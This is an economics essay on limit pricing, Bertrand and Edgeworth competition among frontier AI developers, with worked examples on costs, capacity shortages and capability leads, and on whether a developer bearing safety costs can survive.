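# Limit pricing among frontier AI developers, and whether a safety-constrained rival can survive it

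## What AI developers sell and what it costs them

In limit pricing, a firm with lower costs than its competitor sets its price just low enough that the competitor cannot sell at a profit. In the simplest version of the theory, even a small cost advantage wins the lower-cost firm the whole market. The theory bears on frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks, and several companies sell close substitutes.

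If one of those companies can supply AI more cheaply than the others, does it take the market, and what happens to a competitor that spends more on safety? Safety measures can be expensive, take time, reduce quality or drive customers away. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, diverts many questions about biology and cybersecurity from its strongest public model to weaker ones, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, requires approval before a customer can use its specialised cybersecurity model. Some buyers will prefer a seller without such limits. In the simplest version of the theory, a developer with extra safety costs, however small, would lose every customer to an otherwise identical rival without them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market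 listing, commits it to balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. How far it can do so depends partly on its competitors' prices.

### Subscriptions and tokens

Developers sell access to their models in two main ways. The first is by subscription, where a user pays a flat monthly fee to use the model through an app, usually up to some limit. In June 2026, Gizmodo listed OpenAI's Pro plan at $200 a month and its Business plan at $30 per user a month.

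With metered access, the customer's own software sends requests to the model, and the developer charges for the amount of text that goes in and comes out. The unit is the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form at about 125,000. Developers quote prices per million tokens and charge more for output than for input. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, shows the same standard rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, and rates of $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol.

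OpenAI charges a separate per-token rate for each kind of token. If a customer sends a 125,000-token paper to GPT-6.2 Astra and receives a 2,000-token summary, the input costs $1.00 and the output 8 cents. The same job costs 27 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol. If the customer then asks Astra a second question about the paper, OpenAI can reuse its earlier processing of the text. It charges only $0.40 per million tokens for this "cached" input, so a second answer of the same length costs about 13 cents, plus a fee for storing the text.

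The same model also sells at different prices depending on how fast the buyer wants the answer. Anthropic doubles its rates for a mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast, while OpenAI takes 40% off for eligible requests that can wait up to eight hours. The cost of a job also depends on how many tokens the model uses, so a model with half the price per token saves the buyer nothing if it needs twice as many. Economic models of price competition usually give each seller a single price, which is a fair simplification here as long as one remembers that buyers care about the cost of the finished job.

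A metered customer pays for each additional request, while a subscriber's additional requests add to the developer's costs but not its revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that business customers paying by usage supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Many of their contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. This is close to the assumption in limit-pricing theory that buyers switch as soon as a better offer appears. Anthropic has been trying to change that by offering discounted token rates to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

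### Training and serving

AI developers produce each model they sell through research and training, then run it for users, which is called serving or inference. Researchers run many experiments, some of which lead nowhere, and then train the model, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months of adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds). To serve the model, chips hold the finished parameters in memory and compute each answer token by token.

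Both activities consume computing power, or "compute", which is Anthropic's largest operating expense, according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Serving, which means answering customers' requests, accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spent more on compute for research than for serving in 2025. OpenAI's research and development spending that year, which covers more than compute, exceeded its entire revenue, according to TechSpot.

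### Marginal, fixed, average and sunk cost

The split between training and serving matters because the two kinds of spending respond differently to sales, and economists have separate names for them.

An AI developer's marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, is mostly the cost of the computing needed to answer one more request. It is tiny for a short question and much larger for a task that the model runs on for hours.

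A fixed cost does not depend on how much the firm sells. Training is the main example, because a training run costs the same whether the finished model attracts a thousand users or a hundred million.

Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units sold, so it includes a share of the fixed cost, and that share shrinks as sales grow. In a hypothetical example, a developer has spent 1,000 on training and has a constant marginal cost of 20 per unit. If it sells 50 units, its total cost is 2,000, or an average of 40 per unit. If it sells 100, its total cost is 3,000, or an average of 30. At a price of 35, the developer earns 15 above marginal cost on every unit, but it makes an overall loss if it sells 50 units and a profit if it sells 100.

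A sunk cost is one that a firm has already paid and cannot recover by leaving the market. The cost of a finished training run is almost entirely sunk because the computing has been used up, although a developer that gives up might still sell the model itself. Other fixed costs are only partly sunk. A developer that owns a building full of chips, for example, could sell the chips or rent them out. Because training costs are sunk, a developer that has already trained a model does better to keep selling it at any price above marginal cost than to withdraw it, even if the sales will never repay the training. Training another model is a separate decision, because the developer can still avoid that cost.

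The line between marginal and fixed cost depends on how the developer obtains its chips. Anthropic has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for future computing, and Kahn reports that it must pay much of this even if its customers use little of it. While some of those chips are idle, answering another request adds almost nothing to what Anthropic owes. Once every chip is busy, another request displaces a different customer's request or a research experiment, and the marginal cost is the value of what it displaces. So a developer with spare capacity can afford to charge much less, for a while, than one that has run short.

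Company accounts do not report marginal cost. The nearest thing in them is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying customers, which for an AI developer is mostly the cost of serving:

gross margin = (revenue − cost of serving) ÷ revenue

Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 include a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, which implies about $2.7 billion spent on serving. Gross margin leaves out training, so a developer can have a healthy gross margin and still lose a great deal of money, as Anthropic did that year. It is also an average over all customers, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of serving one more request. Free users make it less reliable still, since they cost money to serve and pay nothing. Epoch AI included the computing for free users when it estimated the cost of running GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025. A developer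 that books free use as marketing would show a higher gross margin than an equally efficient one that books it as a cost of serving.

### Who competes in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest public models: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. In Anthropic's own test results, Fable 5.2 outscores Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra (the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra) on most tasks, but Gemini 4 scores higher on a test of business workflows. Other large American firms have the means to compete. Epoch AI counts Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, with those three as the five labs with the most computing power in late 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Google develop their own AI products, but they also rent computing power to Anthropic, have invested in it and buy its models. Part of what Anthropic spends on serving its customers therefore goes to its competitors.

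Chinese developers are some months behind, and many of them release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can serve them. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The gap may well be different in other fields. China's six leading AI companies still take in only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but revenue understates their effect on prices. A cloud company that serves an open-weight model didn't pay to train it, so it can make money at any price above its own cost of serving. Buyers who can make do with the capability of half a year ago therefore have a cheap alternative, whatever the leading developers charge.

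### One seller, one dominant seller, or several

People who talk about "winning" the AI market often conflate three outcomes. In a winner-takes-all market, one firm makes all the sales. The simplest limit-pricing result predicts this outcome, in which a competitor with higher costs cannot survive. In a winner-takes-most market, one firm dominates and a few small ones survive beside it, perhaps by serving buyers with unusual needs. Web search has looked like this for many years, with Google far ahead of Bing. In a stable oligopoly, several sellers each have a substantial share and none can drive the others out, as with mobile phone networks in many countries.

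All three describe a market at one point in time. If a different developer takes the lead every few months, AI could have one dominant seller on any given day but several strong competitors over a few years. The answer also depends on how the market is defined. One firm might dominate AI for programmers while another dominates consumer chat. A count across the whole industry would then show two strong competitors, even though most buyers face one dominant seller.

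For a developer that spends more on safety, the difference between the second and third outcomes may matter more than the difference between the first and second. A small survivor in a winner-takes-most market stays in business and can cover its serving costs, which shrink with its sales, but the cost of training a frontier model stays the same. To match the leader's next model, a developer with 3% of the market needs roughly the same training run as one with 60%, with a twentieth of the sales to pay for it. It could keep selling AI for years after it stops being a frontier developer.

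## The limit-pricing result and its proof

The simplest limit-pricing model leaves out training. It assumes two firms already have a product to sell and one can supply it more cheaply, then predicts which firm makes the sales and at what price. This is Bertrand competition, named after Joseph Bertrand, who argued in 1883 that two sellers of the same product would keep undercutting each other. The price falls to marginal cost and neither firm makes a profit if their costs are equal, but the outcome is limit pricing if their costs differ.

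### The model

Call the lower-cost firm the leader, with marginal cost c₁, and the other firm the rival, with marginal cost c₂, where c₁ < c₂. Write Q(p) for the number of units that buyers want when the lowest price on offer is p. The result rests on eight assumptions:

1. The two products are identical, so buyers care only about price.
2. Each firm's marginal cost is constant. The millionth unit costs as much to supply as the first.
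3. Neither firm has any fixed cost still to pay.
4. Neither firm has a capacity limit, so either could supply the whole market.
5. All buyers know both prices and buy from the cheaper firm, whichever they used before. At equal prices, each firm gets half the sales.
6. Each firm sets a single price, once, at the same moment as the other.
7. Both firms know the demand and both costs.
8. Each firm tries to make as much profit as it can from these sales. It does not collude with the other firm or accept losses now for the sake of gains later.

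Assumption 4 matters more than it may seem. Tirole explains in a standard textbook that if both firms have little capacity, each sells all it can produce, at the price where demand equals their combined capacity.

Now let pᵐ be the leader's monopoly price, the one it would choose if it had no competitor. If pᵐ is above c₂, the result is:

market price = c₂

leader's sales = Q(c₂)

leader's profit = (c₂ − c₁) × Q(c₂)

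rival's sales and profit = 0

The leader takes the whole market at a price equal to the rival's cost or, in most tellings, just below it.

### The proof by undercutting

Suppose the lowest price offered is p, which is above c₂. If only the leader charges p, the rival sells nothing, but it could take the whole market by charging slightly less than p and earn a profit of nearly p − c₂ per unit. If only the rival charges p, the leader can undercut it in the same way and earn an even larger profit per unit. If both charge p, they share the market, and either can roughly double its sales by cutting its price slightly. In every case at least one firm wants to change its price, so no price above c₂ can last.

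If the leader's price is below c₂, the rival drops out, because it would lose money on every unit it sold. The leader then has every customer, and as long as its price is below pᵐ, a small increase raises its profit, because the higher margin outweighs the lost sales. So the leader raises its price until it is just under c₂, where any further increase would let the rival back in.

Suppose, for example, that demand is 100 minus the price, the leader's cost is 20 and the rival's cost is 30. (These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any company's costs.) If both firms charge 50, buyers want 50 units and each firm sells 25. The leader earns 25 × 30 = 750 and the rival earns 25 × 20 = 500. But the rival could charge 49, sell 51 units by itself and earn 969. The leader could answer with 48 and earn 1,456. Even at 31, the rival could earn 69 by taking the whole market, but at 30 it has nothing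 left to gain. Since the firms set their prices only once, they work through these price cuts beforehand, and buyers see only the final price of 30. At that price, the leader sells 70 units and earns 70 × 10 = 700.

Without a rival, the leader would choose the price that maximises (p − 20)(100 − p). The derivative is 120 − 2p, which is zero at a price of 60. The leader would then sell 40 units and earn 1,600. The rival's presence therefore halves the price and cuts the leader's profit by more than half, even though the rival sells nothing.

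### When the rival's cost sets the price

As long as the limit price is below the leader's monopoly price, the leader's own cost has no effect on what buyers pay. If the leader cuts its cost from 20 to 10, the price stays at 30 and the leader's profit doubles to 1,400. If the rival cuts its cost from 30 to 25 instead, the price falls to 25 and the leader's profit falls to 375. The rival still sells nothing, and all the benefit of its improvement goes to the leader's customers.

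But once the rival's cost reaches the leader's monopoly price, the leader can charge that price and ignore the rival. Its lead is then called drastic. The table shows the example at different values of the rival's cost, with everything else unchanged.

| Rival's cost | Market price | Leader's sales | Leader's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 21 | 79 | 79 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 700 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 1,200 |
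| 50 | 50 | 50 | 1,500 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 70 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |

The leader makes every sale in every row, but it earns very little if its cost lead is small. When the rival's unit cost is 21, the leader has 100% of the market but a profit of only 79, from which it would have to pay any fixed costs.

A leader also cannot always achieve a drastic lead by cutting its own cost. With this demand curve, its monopoly price is (100 + c₁) ÷ 2, which is at least 50 even if its cost is zero. A rival whose cost is below 50 will therefore keep the price below the monopoly level however efficient the leader becomes.

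### The trouble with "just below"

The proof has a gap, because "just below 30" is not a specific price. The leader earns 699.40 at 29.99 and 699.94 at 29.999, and it can always earn more by moving closer to 30. If both firms charge exactly 30, they share the market and the leader's profit drops to 350. No pair of fixed prices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair where neither firm could gain by changing its own price while the other's stayed the same.

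Textbooks avoid this problem in several ways, and Blume (2003), in *Bertrand without fudge*, objects to all of them. Some textbooks allow only prices in whole steps, such as cents, so that the leader can charge 29.99. Some give the leader all the sales when prices tie. Others accept choices that are almost the best available.

Blume shows that the original model has an equilibrium without any of these devices. The leader charges exactly 30, and the rival picks its price at random from a narrow band, say from 30 to 32. The chance that the rival picks exactly 30 is zero, so the firms do not tie and the leader makes all 70 sales. The rival cannot do better, because no price earns it a profit while the leader charges 30. If the leader charges 31, it makes 11 on each unit instead of 10, but half the time the rival's price is lower and the leader sells nothing. Its expected profit is ½ × 11 × 69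 = 379.50, compared with a certain 700 at a price of 30. Even at 30.10, the leader has a 5% chance of losing every customer, and its expected profit falls to about 671.

In general, if the band has width η, the leader's expected profit from a price p inside it is

(p − c₁) × Q(p) × (1 − (p − c₂) ÷ η)

The last factor is the probability that the rival's price is higher than p. If the band is narrow enough, that probability falls faster than the leader's margin grows as p rises, so the leader's best price is c₂. In the example, any width up to about 11.6 is narrow enough. The result only requires the leader to be unsure what the rival will charge, so it can apply even though few firms would set a price at random.

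The same device could support any price between the two costs. For example, if the rival randomises its price just above 25, the leader does best to charge 25. But the rival is then offering to sell at a loss and relying on the leader to undercut it so that nobody accepts. Game theorists call this choice weakly dominated, because a price of 31 would never do worse and would earn a profit if the leader happened to charge more than 31.

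*A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria* (Kartik, 2010) proves that, under mild conditions on demand, the leader sells to the whole market at exactly the rival's cost in every equilibrium where no firm makes a dominated choice. The result extends to more than two firms if only one has the lowest cost, in which case the price equals the second-lowest cost.

Kartik's proof works by contradiction. In the example, the rival never charges 30 or less, because those prices are dominated, so the leader never needs to charge less than 30. Suppose the leader sometimes charges more. Then the rival can expect some profit from a price slightly above 30, so it will not use any price at which it never sells. The leader will not use such a price either, because it can be sure of 700 by charging 30. The highest price each firm ever charges must therefore be the same, because a firm whose highest price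 was above the other's would never sell at it. If the rival sometimes charges exactly that price, the leader must sometimes do so too, and one of them would gain by charging slightly less. If the rival never charges exactly that price, the leader almost never sells when it charges close to it, and would earn more by charging 30. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the leader always charges 30.

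Kartik's result leaves the rival's price open, because infinitely many random pricing patterns would keep the leader at 30. David Myatt and David Ronayne settled the question in 2025 by adding a few captive customers, who buy from one firm without comparing prices, and then letting their number shrink towards zero. In *Revisiting Bertrand Competition with Captive Customers*, according to 190researchblog, the leader still serves the market at a price equal to the second-lowest cost. The higher-cost firms always charge more than their own costs, and each has some chance of charging its full monopoly price, which is 65 for the rival in the example. Ronayne (2026), in *The thrango and the tiger*, calls this the "law of monopoly pricing", under which firms that cannot match the leader post high prices and hope for an inattentive buyer.

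The leader keeps its price at 30 because the rival's price is low often enough. If the leader charged 60, it would earn 1,600 whenever the rival charged more, so the rival can charge more than 60 at most 700 ÷ 1,600, or about 44%, of the time. A high list price from a seller with few customers is therefore weak evidence that its costs are high.

In related work by the same two economists, firms can also spend money to reduce their marginal costs. Ronayne reports that even if the firms start out identical, the theory predicts that one will invest much more than the others and become the cost leader, because a saving on each unit is worth more to a firm that sells more units. The running example is an extreme case. A cost reduction of 1 is worth 70 to the leader but nothing to the rival, which would have to cut its cost by more than 10 to earn anything.

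### Laboratory tests

Dugar and Mitra (2016), in *Bertrand Competition with Asymmetric Marginal Costs*, tested whether people set prices this way. They designed three pricing games for two sellers, keeping the higher-cost seller's marginal cost the same in all three and varying the size of the lower-cost seller's advantage. In all three games, the theory predicts that the price equals the higher cost and the lower-cost seller makes every sale.

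In *The Size of the Cost Asymmetry and Bertrand Competition*, an earlier version of the study, Dugar and Mitra (2009) found that the average market price departed further from the prediction as the cost gap narrowed. They conclude that a smaller gap may lead to higher prices.

The running example suggests a reason. Suppose the leader considers charging 35 instead of 30. If its cost is 20, it gives up a certain profit of 700 for a chance at 975, which is worthwhile only if the rival charges more than 35 at least 72% of the time. If its cost is 29, it gives up a certain 70 for a chance at 390, and 18% is enough. A seller with a small cost advantage has little to lose by hoping the other seller also prices high. Dugar and Mitra developed a broadly similar model, called quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but do not always choose the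 best.

Boone, Larrain Aylwin and colleagues (2012), in *Bertrand competition with asymmetric costs*, did find support for the theory's predictions in the laboratory. The two studies need not conflict, since the theory could predict well at one cost gap and badly at another.

These experiments cast some doubt on the harshest prediction for AI, that a developer whose safety measures raise its costs even slightly will lose every customer. If the price settles above both sellers' costs, the higher-cost seller can sell at a profit. I would give this evidence limited weight, though, because AI companies have far more at stake than people in an experiment and more time to work out the best price.

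### Monopoly and predatory pricing

A leader that has won the market by limit pricing has a 100% share, like a monopolist, but much less power over the price. In the running example, buyers' total gain, meaning the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, is 2,450 at a price of 30 but only 800 at the monopoly price of 60. Buyers keep the larger gain only while the rival remains ready to sell. If the rival closed for good and nobody replaced it, the leader could raise its price to 60.

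Limit pricing also differs from predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below its own cost to drive out a competitor and then raises its price to recover the losses. The leader in the example charges no more than the rival's cost but more than its own, and earns 700 from the start. It would gain nothing by pricing below its own cost, because the rival has no customers to take. At a price of 15, the leader would lose 425.

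The higher-cost firm has more reason to use predation, because it cannot win the market any other way. To take the market from a leader whose cost is 20, the rival would have to charge about 19. It would lose 11 on each of 81 units, or 891 per period, and would have to hope that the leader gave up first. Assumption 8 excludes this strategy, but a rival with patient investors might try it.

Competition law in many countries treats prices below marginal or average cost as potentially predatory. The choice of test matters a lot for AI developers, because only average cost includes training.

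### Limit pricing to keep a newcomer out

The economist Joe Bain began the literature on limit pricing in 1949 by studying potential entrants rather than existing rivals. Bain wanted to explain why some firms had long charged less than the revenue-maximising price, according to Koutsoyiannis (1975), in *Bain's Limit-Pricing Theory*. His answer was that they feared new competitors. CSJMU's university lecture notes, *Bain Theory of Limit Pricing* (2022), define Bain's limit price as the highest price that established firms believe they can charge without inducing entry. It lies above long-run average cost and below the monopoly price.

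However, a newcomer should care about the price after it enters, and it may learn nothing about that from today's price. Suppose the leader in the running example has the market to itself, and the rival would have to pay a modest entry cost of 100. If it entered, competition would bring the price to 30 and the rival would sell nothing. A rival that understands this stays out whatever the leader charges today, so the entry cost lets the leader charge 60 instead of 30.

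Hall explains in *Potential Competition, Limit Pricing, and Price Elevation from Exclusionary Conduct* that an incumbent (the firm already in the market) needs a credible threat to deter entry, meaning one it would still want to carry out after the newcomer arrived. The incumbent has to do something now that it cannot easily undo and that will make it harder for the newcomer to compete later, such as installing machinery that lowers its own future costs or building up a customer base that would find it troublesome to switch. A low price that it could quickly raise again is not a credible threat.

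Hall's main example is Microsoft, which charged $143 for Windows and Office together in 2002. In Hall's model, Microsoft would have charged $354 without any threat of entry. The low price made the software so common, and so familiar to its users, that a newcomer could have expected only about $38 billion of revenue in present value, roughly what a full rival to both products would have cost to develop, market and support. In the model, Microsoft gained slightly more revenue by keeping newcomers out ($153 billion) than it would have by letting one in ($148 billion).

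The Bertrand result does not require a credible threat. The rival is already in the market with its own price, and 30 is the leader's most profitable response. The leader would choose 30 even if it cared only about that day's sales.

According to *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), a low price alone can affect entry only if the newcomer does not know the incumbent's costs. The price can then be a signal of those costs. Suppose that the newcomer in the example thinks the leader's cost could be either 20 or 40. Without any threat of entry, a leader with a cost of 20 would charge 60 and one with a cost of 40 would charge 70. But if a price of 60 were enough to deter entry, the high-cost leader might charge 60 as well, since its profit would fall only from 900 to 800. A low-cost leader may therefore have to charge well under 60, so that a high-cost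 leader would not find the price worth copying.

In that case the newcomer learns the leader's costs, and it enters only when it would have entered had it known them from the start. If both kinds of leader charge the same price, the newcomer learns nothing from the price and has to guess. Roberts and Milgrom show that entry can be less likely, as likely or more likely than it would be if the newcomer knew the costs. This kind of signalling is plausible in AI, where companies do not publish their marginal costs. A deep price cut might persuade a competitor's investors that the leader can serve its models very cheaply, whether or not it can.

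The entry version of the theory also applies to developers that already sell AI. Each time one of them considers training another model, like a newcomer, it has to predict the price it will face after spending the money.

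## Three kinds of lead: cheaper serving, more computing, better models

In the basic limit-pricing model, the leader's only advantage is a lower marginal cost. An AI developer can also be ahead because it has more computing power than its competitors or a better model. A rival that could survive one kind of lead might not survive another, though people often treat all three as one race.

### The cost of a finished task

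Cheaper serving is the textbook cost lead. A developer can achieve it with better chips, software that keeps the chips busier, or a model design that needs less computation per token. Google serves its models on its own chips, which may make them cheaper to run, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. Forlini reports that Anthropic rents several kinds of chips and spent years building software that assigns work among them.

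But models differ in how many tokens they use and how often they succeed, so the better measure is

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

This assumes the buyer can recognise a failed attempt and retry with the same chance of success. At a 50% success rate, for example, a finished task takes two attempts on average.

A model with dearer tokens can easily be the cheaper one to use. Sacra lists output tokens at $10 per million for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $20 per million for Claude Opus 5.5. Suppose a company wants to fix a software bug, and the two models perform as in the table. (The prices are real, but the token counts and success rates are invented, and the example ignores input tokens.)

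| | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $20 |
| Tokens per attempt | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $3 | $4 |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per finished task | $6 | $5 |

Opus costs twice as much as Sonnet per token and a third more per attempt, but it is cheaper per finished task because it needs an average of 1.25 attempts rather than two. The difference grows if someone has to check each attempt. If each check takes $4 of an employee's time, a finished task costs $14 with Sonnet and $10 with Opus.

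The same arithmetic applies to the developers' own costs, and so to the limit price. Suppose a rival's model performs like Sonnet in the table and costs $4 per million tokens to serve. The rival then spends $2.40 per finished task. A leader whose model performs like Opus averages 250,000 tokens per finished task, so it can charge up to $9.60 per million tokens before the rival can match its price per task. Even if the leader's own cost were $8 per million tokens, twice the rival's, it would spend only $2.00 per task, so comparing costs per token would misidentify the lower-cost firm.

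The number of tokens per task also depends on the price. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a theoretical model of the AI industry in which businesses that build on AI choose how elaborate to make their systems. More reasoning steps, tools and stored context improve the results but use more tokens. When tokens become cheaper, these businesses build more elaborate systems, and if they respond strongly enough, their total spending on tokens rises.

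Demand that responds this strongly would make a cost lead more powerful. In the running example, the leader's cost lead is drastic only if the rival's cost is at least 60. If each 1% price cut raised sales by 2% instead, the monopoly price would be twice the leader's marginal cost, or 40. A rival with a cost of 40 would then not constrain the leader's price.

The formula doesn't apply when the weaker model's success rate on a task is zero. No number of cheap attempts will then finish the task, so the other developer's advantage is a capability lead.

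### A leader that runs out of computing

A developer with more chips than its competitors can serve more customers, but it may spend just as much per request as they do. The basic model cannot represent this kind of lead because it assumes that either firm could supply the whole market.

Suppose the leader in the running example, with a cost of 20, has only enough computing for 40 units, while the rival, with a cost of 30, has plenty. At a price of 30, buyers want 70 units, which is 30 more than the leader can supply. If the leader's 40 units go to the buyers who value them most, the remaining buyers demand 60 − p units from the rival at price p. The rival's profit, (p − 30)(60 − p), is greatest at a price of 45, where the rival sells 15 units and earns 225.

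The leader cannot take this profit away by cutting its price, because it has nothing more to sell. If it raises its price above 45, the rival has the lower price, sells 55 units and earns 825. So the rival can always earn at least 225 by charging 45.

No pair of prices is stable. The rival can be sure of a profit, so its price must be above 30. If the leader's price is lower than the rival's, the leader sells all 40 units and could charge slightly more without losing a sale. If the rival's price is lower, the rival serves everyone and the leader would do better to undercut it. If the prices are equal, the rival could roughly double its sales by charging slightly less.

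The economist Francis Edgeworth recognised that limited capacity could make prices cycle. In the example, the firms undercut each other until the leader's price reaches about 33.38. If the rival undercut that price, it would earn no more than the 225 it can make from the leftover buyers, so it raises its price back to 45. The leader then raises its price to just under 45, and the undercutting starts again.

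If the firms set their prices only once, in equilibrium both choose them at random, which in practice would look like unpredictable discounts. The leader charges between 33.38 and 45, averaging about 36. The rival charges 45 slightly more than half the time and less otherwise. The leader's expected profit is about 535, compared with 700 when it had unlimited capacity, and the rival's is 225 instead of zero.

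The figure of 225 depends on who gets the leader's 40 units. If the leader serves buyers in random order, some of those it turns away will be willing to pay a lot. When the leader charges 30, for instance, the rival could charge 65, sell 15 units and earn 525. Buyers may also avoid a cheap seller that is likely to turn them away. *A General Model of Bertrand–Edgeworth Duopoly* (Allison and Lepore, 2025) includes a case where buyers weigh a lower price against the risk of going without. AI customers face a similar choice between a cheap service whose usage limits they often hit and a more expensive one that is always available.

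### How much computing it takes to exclude a rival

To exclude the rival, the leader needs enough capacity to serve everyone who would buy at the limit price, which in the example means 70 units. If the leader's capacity K is less than that, the rival can be sure of a profit of ((70 − K) ÷ 2)².

| Leader's capacity | Rival's price to leftover buyers | Rival's expected profit | Leader's expected profit |
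| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 45 | 225 | 535 |
| 50 | 40 | 100 | 573 |
| 60 | 35 | 25 | 622 |
| 70 | none left | 0 | 700 |

Each additional 10 units of capacity adds more to the leader's profit than the 10 before. The last 10 add the most, 78, because they exclude the rival altogether. Exclusion therefore tends to be all or nothing, depending on the cost of computing. If the leader had to rent its capacity in advance at 5 per unit, it would do best to rent 70 units and exclude the rival. At 6 per unit, it would do better to rent only about 30 and leave the rest of the market alone.

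Now suppose the leader has unlimited computing and the rival has only enough for 20 units. The leader is ahead in both cost and capacity. It could still exclude the rival by charging 30, which would earn it 700. But if it lets the rival sell its 20 units, it can sell 30 units to the remaining buyers at 50 and earn 900. The leader therefore prefers to tolerate the rival, and the rival can expect to earn about 71. If the rival could supply more than about 27 units, it would take too many customers, and the leader would go back to limit pricing. Economists call this judo economics, after a 1983 paper by Gelman and Salop. The small firm survives by staying small enough that the leader would earn less by excluding it.

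Both firms may be short of computing. If the leader has 30 units and the rival has 20, both sell everything they have at a price of 50, earning profits of 900 and 400. Neither would gain from more capacity, even if it were free. This is also the outcome of Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the market sets the price.

*Bertrand-Edgeworth duopoly with unit cost asymmetry* (Deneckere and Kovenock, 1996) studies firms that choose their capacities first and then compete on price. It shows that when costs are unequal, the firms need not end up with the Cournot capacities, because the lower-cost firm has more reason to price its rival out of the market. In the running example, this happens when the rival's cost rises above 36. At 36, the leader earns 1,024 whether it shares the market as in Cournot competition or charges 36 and takes all of it. At 40, sharing earns the leader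 1,111 and exclusion earns it 1,200, so it would install enough capacity for the whole market.

The number of rivals matters too. If two firms with a cost of 30 both had plenty of computing, they would compete for the leftover buyers until the price fell to 30. The leader would sell its 40 units and earn 400, while the other two would sell at no profit. A higher-cost rival therefore benefits most from the leader's shortage of computing when other rivals are short of it too.

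### The computing shortage of 2026

Leading developers were short of computing in 2026. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That was about half of its computing bill for the quarter, and the prospectus describes it as costing "significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter.

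Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed the change mainly on the cost of short-term computing and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%.

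The leader in the example could serve only 40 units, but a developer that can buy more computing at a higher price can exceed such a limit. Suppose the leader's first 40 units cost 20 each and any more cost 28. It can still take the whole market at a price of 30, but it earns only 460 instead of 700. If the extra units cost 35, it would lose money on each of them at that price, and the rival could stay in the market. An average cost taken from a developer's accounts could therefore be well below the cost of serving additional customers, which is the cost that matters for limit pricing. Anthropic's third-quarter figures do not show how large this difference was, because its computing bill covers research as well as serving.

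Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. Anthropic also rents computing from SpaceX, which develops competing models, and agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Cape Fear Advisors estimated that the total could reach about $3.1 billion a month after further deals. Either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice after initial periods that run to January and March 2027.

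In the running example, the rival would refuse such a deal. Raising the leader's capacity from 40 to 70 would add 165 to the leader's profit but cost the rival 225, so the leader's gain would not cover the rival's loss. SpaceX may have agreed because, with several other developers competing, it did not expect to win many of the customers that Anthropic would otherwise turn away. Withholding its chips would therefore have gained it much less than in a market of two.

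Google has been rationing computing within the company. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an October podcast interview that Google DeepMind's research on frontier models gets computing first, at the expense of short-term revenue. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports Pichai's view that the shortage was industry-wide and that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to secure capacity for 2027. Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead, so it had settled much of its 2026 supply in 2024. Pichai has some interest in making computing sound scarce, since Google sells it, but Anthropic's willingness to pay extra for it also suggests a shortage.

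Google's choice also shows how a lead in computing can turn into a better model. Using chips for research instead of serving customers gives up revenue now, but may produce a model that customers will pay more for later.

### Better models and identical buyers

A capability lead is the extra value that buyers get from the leader's model compared with the rival's. If every buyer places the same value V on the difference, the result is very similar to ordinary limit pricing:

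limit price = c₂ + V

leader's profit per unit = V − (c₁ − c₂)

Suppose the leader's model costs 3 per unit to serve, the rival's costs 1, and every buyer would pay 5 more for the leader's. The rival cannot afford to charge less than 1. At that price, buyers would pay up to 6 for the leader's model, so the leader charges 6 or just under and takes the whole market. It earns about 3 per unit even though its model costs three times as much to serve.

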